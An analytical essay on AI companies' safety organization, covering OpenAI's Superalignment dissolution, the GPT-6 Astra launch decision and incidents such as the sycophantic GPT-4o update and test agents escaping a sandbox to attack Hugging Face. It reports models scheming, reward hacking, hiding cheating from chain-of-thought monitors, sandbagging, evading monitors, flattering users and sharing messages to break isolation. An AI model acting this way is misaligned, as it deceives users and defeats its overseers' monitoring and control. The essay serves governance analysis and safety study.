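| Automated interpretability | Superalignment | Interpretability researchers at OpenAI | Sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 and sparse circuits | Interpretability continued; the automated part is unclear |
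| Long-term policy readiness | AGI Readiness | Several teams, then Strategic Futures; AVERI outside | OpenAI's paper on international security | Split up, partly moved and later partly rebuilt |
| Mission oversight | Mission Alignment for promotion, the board committee for decisions | The board committee; no announced owner for promotion | Achiam's writing as chief futurist | Formal oversight continued; the team's own work changed, then lost its leader |

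Counting papers by publication date can make a dissolved team look productive after it has ended. In June and July 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it published several papers with Leike among the contributors. In one, a model called CriticGPT pointed out bugs in code to help human reviewers. Another used a sparse autoencoder to find 16 million features in GPT-4. A third trained strong models to write solutions that weaker ones could check. The work dated from before the dissolution, and any drop in output that the dissolution caused would have shown up later.

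Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, also stayed at OpenAI. Baker later led research on monitoring models' reasoning, and Gao worked on the sparse autoencoders and then on the sparse circuits. If the sparse-circuits method scaled to the most capable models, it might reduce the need for automated inspection, but OpenAI has so far demonstrated it only on small ones.

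### Whether the later research asks the same questions

According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that he didn't feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects." OpenAI's later alignment research is more than safety-adjacent, but it is harder to establish whether that research still addresses the Superalignment team's problem of how to supervise work that people can't judge.

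*Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) begins with rules people wrote. OpenAI's researchers gave a reasoning model the text of a safety policy and collected its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also had the policy, graded them. The researchers then trained the first model on the best examples with the policy removed, so that it learned to recall the rules and apply them. It got better at refusing dangerous requests and refused fewer harmless ones, and people didn't have to label the answers.

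The AI grader is a modest form of scalable oversight. But a person can usually tell whether an answer follows the policy by reading both, so the method doesn't help much with answers that nobody can evaluate.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, applied the same method to scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They trained models on principles that forbid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or deliberately underperforming, and tested them in situations unlike those in training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

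This is close to Superalignment's plan to stress-test its methods. The main difference is that OpenAI and Apollo didn't plant the misalignment, so they had to infer from the models' behavior whether it was still there.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), which Baker led, is probably the closest match to the old agenda. GPT-4o read a more capable model's chain of thought during coding tasks and often flagged plans to make the tests pass without doing the work. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught many more of these cheats than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalized the model for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

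The monitoring experiment shows that a weaker supervisor can detect a stronger model's bad work, as long as the stronger model reasons openly. Burns and colleagues had asked what a weaker supervisor can teach a stronger model. A company needs an answer to both questions, because detecting bad work doesn't supply good work to train on.

OpenAI's more recent job advertisements describe research with a similar emphasis. In a later version of *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the team studies how to train models to understand a request, act on it faithfully, check what they did and report their limitations. The advertisement no longer defines the team's subject by the limits of human supervision. In the team's work on confessions, a model answers and then reports any shortcomings of the answer, including reward hacking. Researchers reward the confession only for honesty, so the model keeps the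 reward for its answer even if it admits that it cheated.

An honest confession could help with work that people can't judge, since the model would point out flaws they had missed. To train for honesty, though, someone has to know whether a confession is true. Researchers can check this when a model has edited a test file, but they can't easily check a model's claim that it found no flaw in a proof nobody else understands. In such cases they again face work they can't judge.

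Another team still works on more of the long-term question. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, it studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and it also builds monitors for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It expects projects to aim directly at improving future models and to last about three to six months, whereas Superalignment had given itself four years. Short projects can add up to a long program, but a researcher might struggle to get approval for an idea that would only matter for a superintelligence.

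OpenAI also kept the idea of an automated researcher but broadened its purpose beyond alignment. Achiam said in 2025 that the company expected to build an AI researcher and hoped it would help find cures for diseases. Anthropic's 2026 experiment continues the Superalignment plan more directly than anything OpenAI has published.

### How much the dissolutions explain

OpenAI's publications show only part of its research. An OpenAI researcher who joined the Alignment team in January 2025 wrote in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that there was more safety research inside the company than they had expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. OpenAI said in *Hello World*, the new blog's first post, that it would share work it otherwise wouldn't have published. An increase in posts after the blog launched could simply mean that researchers had somewhere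 to put them. Because some research goes unpublished, the lack of a recent OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalization is only weak evidence that the company stopped studying it.

The departures and dissolutions also happened too close together to separate their effects. Within about three months, Superalignment was dissolved and lost its leaders and several of its main researchers, while OpenAI was putting more emphasis on testing current models. Leike might have taken his agenda to Anthropic even if OpenAI had kept the team under a new leader. The same problem applies to AGI Readiness, because Brundage wanted to publish freely and would have left the company whatever happened to his colleagues.

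Nobody can know what these teams would have done if OpenAI had kept them. The closest comparison is Google DeepMind's amplified oversight subteam, which stayed together under much the same leaders and still hadn't published its main debate experiments after two years. Scalable oversight may be slow work for any team. If so, OpenAI's decision to dissolve Superalignment explains less of the missing progress than critics suppose.

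OpenAI compares less well with DeepMind on the direction of its research. DeepMind's subteam was still working on tasks that people can't judge, whereas most of the research OpenAI has published since 2024 deals with failures that a person could recognize once someone pointed them out. OpenAI might have made the same shift if it had kept the Superalignment team, since language models were by then doing more work on their own and causing more such failures. But the team had its own four-year goal, so it would at least have had to debate the change.

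## Whether measuring danger and reducing it should be separate jobs

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 mostly to measure how dangerous new models were, and left much of the work of making them safer to other teams. The company denies reports that it has since disbanded Preparedness. Either way, it still has to test its models and make them safer, and people disagree about whether the same team should do both.

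### From threat model to launch decision

Companies with frontier safety frameworks follow roughly the same steps before a release. One example of a risk is that criminals use a model to break into a bank.

1. **Threat model.** Staff describe how the harm could happen and where the criminals would need the model's help, for example to find an unknown flaw in the bank's software.
2. **Evaluation.** Testers measure whether the model can give that help, preferably on a version that doesn't refuse.
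3. **Capability threshold.** Someone judges whether the results put the model above a level of danger that the company defined in advance.
4. **Mitigation.** Engineers add protections, such as refusal training and monitoring.
5. **Test of the mitigation.** A red team tries to get past them.
6. **Launch decision.** Someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI collects evaluation results in a Capabilities Report and evidence about protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can do so without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision.

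The table compares this with the other two companies. The sign-off rules listed for Anthropic come from the 2025 version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 around regular risk reports, and those for Google DeepMind come from its 2025 framework. The table matches teams to steps based on their known work, since the frameworks mostly don't assign these steps to named teams.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
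|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Safety staff; the Safety Advisory Group approves it | Frontier Red Team and Safeguards | Frontier Safety, with other Google teams |
| Evaluation | Safety staff and outside testers | Frontier Red Team and outside testers | Frontier Safety and partner teams |
| Capability threshold | Safety Advisory Group reviews the results | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | A governance body approves the response plan |
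| Mitigation | Safety, research and security staff | Safeguards, alignment and security staff | Gemini, product and security teams |
| Test of the mitigation | Internal and outside red teams | Safeguards staff and outside bug hunters | A red team, preferably separate from the builders |
| Sign-off on launch | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body |
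| Power to overrule | The board | The board, under its ordinary powers | No appeal body named |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The 2025 policy also required that, before a launch, the two executives share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

None of these companies keeps measurement and mitigation fully apart. At OpenAI, the reports on measurement and mitigation go to the same committee and then to the same executive. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which mainly studies what the newest models can do, also prototypes defenses. The practical question is how far up the hierarchy the two jobs should stay separate.

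### The case for separate jobs

The simplest argument for separating the two jobs is that people shouldn't grade their own work, since an engineer who overlooked an attack while building a filter will probably overlook it again when testing the filter. The argument is stronger for capability evaluations, because a bad result creates a duty to act. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what counts as adequate. A tester's result can therefore give colleagues months of extra work. If the tester's own team has to do that work, or has a launch date to meet, everyone on it has a reason to hope for a low score.

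Testers usually find more capability the longer they look, because they can improve the prompts, give the model better tools or let it run for another day. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A team that hopes for a low score may stop early, and it will then nearly always underestimate the model's capability, even if it reports its results honestly.

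OpenAI has a partial remedy for this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, describes treating some models as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule out that they had. Under that practice, a cursory evaluation doesn't automatically clear a model. But someone still has to judge when the evidence is good enough to rule the danger out, and it is better if that person isn't under pressure to decide quickly.

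### Three lines of defense and internal audit

Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt a model common in banking and other industries.

The first line consists of the people who build and run the product, and who are responsible for managing its risks day to day. The second line consists of specialists in risk, safety or compliance, who advise the builders and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, whose staff check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to management.

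For the coding model that edits its tests, the first line would be the post-training team, which would have to fix the behavior. A risk team in the second line might set a test for cheating that every coding model has to pass, and question a claim that the latest one passed. An internal auditor would leave the testing to others and ask whether anyone had read the results, what happened the last time a model failed, and why the board hadn't heard about it.

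Schuett thought the model could expose gaps in how a company covers risks, make its risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management. He developed the last point in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), which argues that internal auditors could find practices that exist on paper but don't work, give directors a more accurate idea of current risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

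OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks like a second-line body, although management appoints it. The framework has less that resembles a third line. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but under OpenAI's rules it demands them from the company's leadership, which it is supposed to oversee. An internal auditor would give the committee its own source of information. This might have been useful in May 2026, when warning signs before the Hugging Face attack didn't reach the responsible leaders. Directors who relied on those leaders for information could hardly have asked about the signs.

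Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognize an ineffective practice. The last limitation may be the most serious for AI companies. A bank's auditor can compare a loan book with well-established standards, but an auditor at an AI company who can't tell a strong capability evaluation from a weak one can confirm little more than that the company ran one.

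### Why testers need the builders' skills

The best argument against separating the two jobs is that a model's full ability is hard to measure, and the people who know how it was trained are the most likely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released in September, has several good examples.

One test had 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat. OpenAI used the expert consensus score of 80% as its warning level. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous questions, and it refused many of these. When the testers counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That figure is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. But a tester who ignored the refusals would have reported the effect of safety training as a lack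 of ability.

Other errors ran in the opposite direction. In one test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out the number anyway, because the name of a setting in the test's software included "single_true." OpenAI's staff discovered this by reading transcripts and retired the test, partly for that reason.

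On ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the original score was not entirely misleading.

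A more fundamental difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

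Astra did this under instruction, so the test isn't evidence that it sandbags by choice. But the result means that a capability score depends on an alignment claim, that the model was trying. Evaluators can't establish this just by writing harder questions. They need help from people who study the model's motives and training, and those people often work on the mitigations.

None of this requires the testers to report to the builders. A company could give an independent team a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, full transcripts, and a few hours a week with the engineers. It would be harder to give them the habit of noticing when a score looks wrong, which mostly comes from working with models every day.

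### A capability score is not a risk estimate

The second argument against separation is that a test that leaves out the mitigations says little about how much danger a released model poses. Suppose a company has two models and tests both on the same set of cyberattack tasks. Model A can do 40% of them when nothing holds it back, and Model B can do 80%. Model B also has better safeguards, so a malicious request gets past them only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for Model A. (All the numbers are invented.)

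If $c$ is the share of tasks the model can do, $p$ is the chance that one request gets through and $n$ is the number of tries an attacker has, the chance of a successful attack on a random task is

$$c \times \left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)$$

This assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker only has to get through once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do without safeguards | 40% | 80% |
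| Chance that one request gets through | 20% | 5% |
| Successful attacks with 1 try | 8% | 4% |
| Successful attacks with 20 tries | 40% | 51% |

Judged by capability, Model B is twice as dangerous as Model A. It is half as dangerous when an attacker gives up after one try, but more dangerous again when the attacker keeps trying. To know which comparison matters, the company has to know how quickly it bans people who keep making suspicious requests. Banning them is probably the job of an enforcement team that neither ran the evaluation nor built the filter.

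Real models can also swap rank when the safeguards change. On one set of defensive tasks that required a demonstration exploit, OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5%. For users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted security specialists, the figures were 92% and 90%. These rates measure how much legitimate work gets through, not risk, but they show that a single score means little unless one knows which safeguards were on.

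OpenAI originally planned to repeat its capability evaluations with the mitigations in place. It dropped this plan in 2025 and called the approach "flawed." The company didn't elaborate, but the likely problem is that a low score would only show that the safeguards blocked the evaluators' prompts, and a determined attacker would write new ones. OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately. Under its governance framework, if the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) is above an acceptable level, the company has to add protections or not deploy the model.

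The plain capability score is still necessary because safeguards can fail all at once if someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, and they may not help if someone steals the model. The score indicates how much harm could follow in either case. A company needs both numbers and someone who understands how each was produced.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a broad goal.

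OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models, not just slow it, until it had specified the necessary standards. OpenAI had never said what those standards were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

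It is debatable whether OpenAI broke its own rule. On August 7 it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it held its largest training run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. But it seems to have been setting the standard while trying to meet it. Separate testers can't do much about that. They can report whether a model passes, but their independence matters less if the people who need it to pass also choose the pass mark.

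OpenAI's own experts ran the most important tests. They told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, gave it up to 64 copies to work with, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra got full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

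Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. According to the system card, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

On this evidence, OpenAI's own testers reached the more alarming conclusion. Perhaps they gave Astra more time and computing power, or the two groups meant different things by "hardened." The result is still a useful counterexample to the suspicion that a company's evaluators will always play down what they find. But it isn't typical, because after the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier, missing another cyber risk would have been very damaging for OpenAI.

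OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model's protections but does not name the team responsible for them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more cyberattack requests. In a set of jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of such requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also made the model stricter with suspicious accounts and added a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

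The post uses "we" for both the people who measured Astra and the people who protected it. By then, if OpenAI's account of its structure is right, its cybersecurity research leader reported to Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. Safety Systems has traditionally built the safeguards, so she probably oversaw both measurement and mitigation, at a level well below the executive who decided on the launch.

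OpenAI wrote in the system card that its internal Safeguards Report had informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It published a summary of that report but not the recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the group had doubts or whether its advice changed anything. The summary also didn't describe the role of the board's committee.

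OpenAI announced in a single post on September 1 that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organizations, and said paying customers and outside programmers would get access in the coming days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). At first it gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access through Daybreak Blue to follow.

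OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in its own protections. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when told to try. The monitor that OpenAI added for customers runs alongside the model, so Astra might do damage before the monitor stops it. Someone inside the company evidently tested the mitigations hard enough to expose these weaknesses, and OpenAI published the results. It launched Astra anyway because it judged that the model was much less likely than Sol to overstep its instructions.

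OpenAI later made the procedure stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see all of them.

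### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators have less reason than employees to protect a launch date, whether or not they separate measurement from mitigation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both Astra's knowledge and its safeguards. The safeguarded version refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

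But independence is not much use without access. OpenAI asked four private red-teaming organizations to look for serious jailbreaks in Astra, and gave them more information than a customer would get, such as which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. They found none that met the criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which the company then fixed. The outside testers may also have had a version with some of the holes already closed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a negative result from outside testers partly reflects what they were allowed to see.

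The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could do this only for problems that take a person under 4 minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has more opportunity to evade a monitor. But the institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, where evasion would matter most. It made no claim about whether monitoring Astra works overall.

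Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which outsiders review the company's argument as well as its model. In 2025, it reported that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company or its users was very low but not negligible. Its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside nonprofit, METR, both reviewed the report. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

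That sort of disagreement is valuable because a company that is right about a weak model for poor reasons may use the same reasons on a stronger model and be wrong. An internal review team might raise the same objection, but the company wouldn't have to publish it, and readers would have to trust that the team was independent. However, METR could only work with the information that Anthropic gave it, and it reviewed an argument the company had already written.

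Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see which tests the company decided not to run, or ask why a test ended after two days. They could also check whether the recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group matched the evidence, which nobody outside the company could do for Astra.

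An embedded evaluator could still end up well informed but without influence. The pledges don't give outsiders a veto over a launch, so the chief executive would still decide. Much depends on the contracts, including who pays the evaluators, whether the company can replace them and whether they can publish a finding it dislikes. If they can't publish, the board and the public will learn of a serious disagreement only when the company chooses to tell them.

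## Who owns model behavior: incidents between safety and product teams

Frontier safety frameworks cover a few severe dangers, and companies have procedures for deciding whether one of those dangers should delay a launch. Companies have been less clear about everyday conduct, such as whether a model flatters people or stays within the limits of a task. That conduct depends on the staff who train the model, the product engineers who write its instructions and the safety researchers who test it. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of whether this division leaves problems without an owner.

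### A test for ownership gaps

After an accident, it's tempting to blame the organization chart. An incident should count as an ownership gap only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone in the company noticed a warning before the harm occurred.
2. More than one team held part of the information, or part of the means to respond.
3. None of those teams had both the duty and the power to act.

A manager in charge of launches who reads a warning and launches anyway has made an ordinary mistake, however bad the result. The company can retrain or replace that manager. But if nobody owned the decision, replacing staff wouldn't fix the problem, because the decision would still have no owner.

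Patterns that investigators find only after an accident don't count as warnings, because they can find some pattern after nearly any accident. The third condition has to concern the people who knew about the warning, because a chief executive can stop almost anything.

### The sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

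During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

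Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an invented example shows. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter the user. The honest reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.30 on user ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.50 and 0.90. OpenAI then adds user ratings as 30% of the total score. Memory lets the flattering reply mention the user's past successes, which raises its main score to 0.60. With either change alone, the honest reply still has the higher total, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.69 to 0.65.

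| Changes made | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User ratings only | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training favors the honest reply if either change is made alone, but the flattering reply if both are made together. A team that tested each change only on its own would approve both.

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, in several ways.

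| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the launch | Mostly about harm by malicious users |

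The user trial was not a fully independent test of the update, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would naturally do well in the trial.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call." After two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday, April 27, they tried to limit the damage by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

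The testers' unease was a vague warning. Other staff had been researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, but launch testing did not yet include this work. So several groups probably each knew about part of the problem, though OpenAI didn't name them in its review.

The third condition is harder to judge. Someone weighed the testers' doubts and decided to launch, which looks like a mistake by an owner, but the launch rules gave that person little reason to do otherwise. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, while its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) were mostly used to track progress. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, yet nobody had to show that a new model complied. The launch decision was therefore an ordinary mistake, though the missing sycophancy test was probably an ownership gap. OpenAI wrote only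 that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible knew about the research on emotional reliance.

In OpenAI's defense, a company that withheld every update that felt slightly off to someone might never release one. OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules, saying it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

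Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, aptly compared OpenAI's review to a good postmortem of a service outage. Engineers who write such postmortems often avoid blaming individuals so that colleagues will speak openly. OpenAI explained a great deal about what failed, but did not state who had to approve a model's behavior before the incident or who would do so afterwards.

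### The Model Behavior team

OpenAI changed part of that arrangement a few months later. In an August 2025 memo, Mark Chen told staff that the Model Behavior team would join Post Training, a larger group under Max Schwarzer, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch report republished by Ammon News. The news came out in September. The Model Behavior team had about 14 researchers, who shaped how OpenAI's models interact with people. Joanne Jang, its founding leader, left the team to start OAI Labs, a research group that would invent new interfaces, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025).

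There is no public evidence that the sycophantic update caused the move, but the move does address part of the problem. Before, if a researcher in Model Behavior thought user ratings were making ChatGPT too agreeable, someone in Post Training had to change the rewards. Now both people work in the same group, so one manager is responsible for ChatGPT's personality and can have the model retrained.

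The drawback is that the group that chooses the rewards also includes many of the people best able to notice when the rewards have gone wrong. In April, the useful warning came from people who distrusted good scores. Staff might find it harder to voice that distrust to the manager whose team produced the scores. OpenAI's new launch rules could offset this if someone outside Post Training applies them.

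Post Training can't fix everything, either. In a 2026 advertisement for personality work in post-training, OpenAI told applicants that solutions "may involve data, training, evals, product changes, or all of the above." At Anthropic, the Alignment team works on Claude's ideal persona as well as on unexpected model behavior, so a complaint that the assistant is too flattering would more naturally go to safety researchers. OpenAI put its safety teams under research in July 2026, so the difference between the companies may now be smaller than the team names suggest.

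### Grok's instructions

xAI's failures with its chatbot Grok in 2025 came, by the company's account, mostly from the instructions and software around the model. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X, Musk's social network, asked it about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization and got around the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

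Then in July, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software that fed posts to Grok, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, Grok had outdated instructions, which included reflecting the tone of the posts it answered and not worrying about offending people who were politically correct.

If xAI's explanation is right, the May failure happened because somebody bypassed the company's review process, not because of an ownership gap. The February incident had already shown that an employee could change the prompt alone, but xAI didn't say who was supposed to prevent a repeat. Even less information is available about July, because xAI hasn't shown whether anyone noticed a warning before the update or what its promised monitoring team did during those 16 hours.

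These cases differ from the sycophantic update because the company could change Grok's behavior overnight without retraining it. If a post-training team had been the sole owner of behavior, its remit would have missed the immediate causes xAI gave. The engineers who control the prompt and the surrounding software should therefore also be responsible for checking what their changes do. Even if those causes lay outside the model, that only partly excuses the model's training, because a better-trained model might have refused to praise Hitler whatever tone it was supposed to reflect.

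### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026, companies also had to ask who was responsible for agents that were still being tested. In July, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, found a way through it to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly looking for answers to the test, much as a coding model might edit its tests to get a better score.

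In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described several occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
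| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the package service | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | The attack continued |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The distinction matters because the June 27 warning did reach people who could respond. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run or could only give advice. If they had that authority, they were owners who made a mistake; otherwise, the power belonged to someone else, who may not have known about the message board.

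Other groups' work also contributed to the incident. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and cheating, which made this behavior more common. The evaluation's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The people responsible for the training, the evaluation and the package service could each have reduced the danger, but none could see all of it from their own work.

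OpenAI also had protections that it hadn't applied to this evaluation. It was monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in this evaluation. In a later experiment, giving a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and tools made it less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test, sometimes 100 or more times less likely. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI had improved its detection of such behavior after studying the incident.

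The Hugging Face attack is the strongest case of an ownership gap among these incidents. Staff noticed warnings more than six weeks before the attack, and several teams had relevant information. OpenAI's planned changes also suggest that the third condition applied. The company is specifying which teams must respond to misaligned behavior, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It explained in the technical report that such behaviors "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." A company with a clear owner for these problems would have needed fewer clarifications.

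OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Now the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It is also training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

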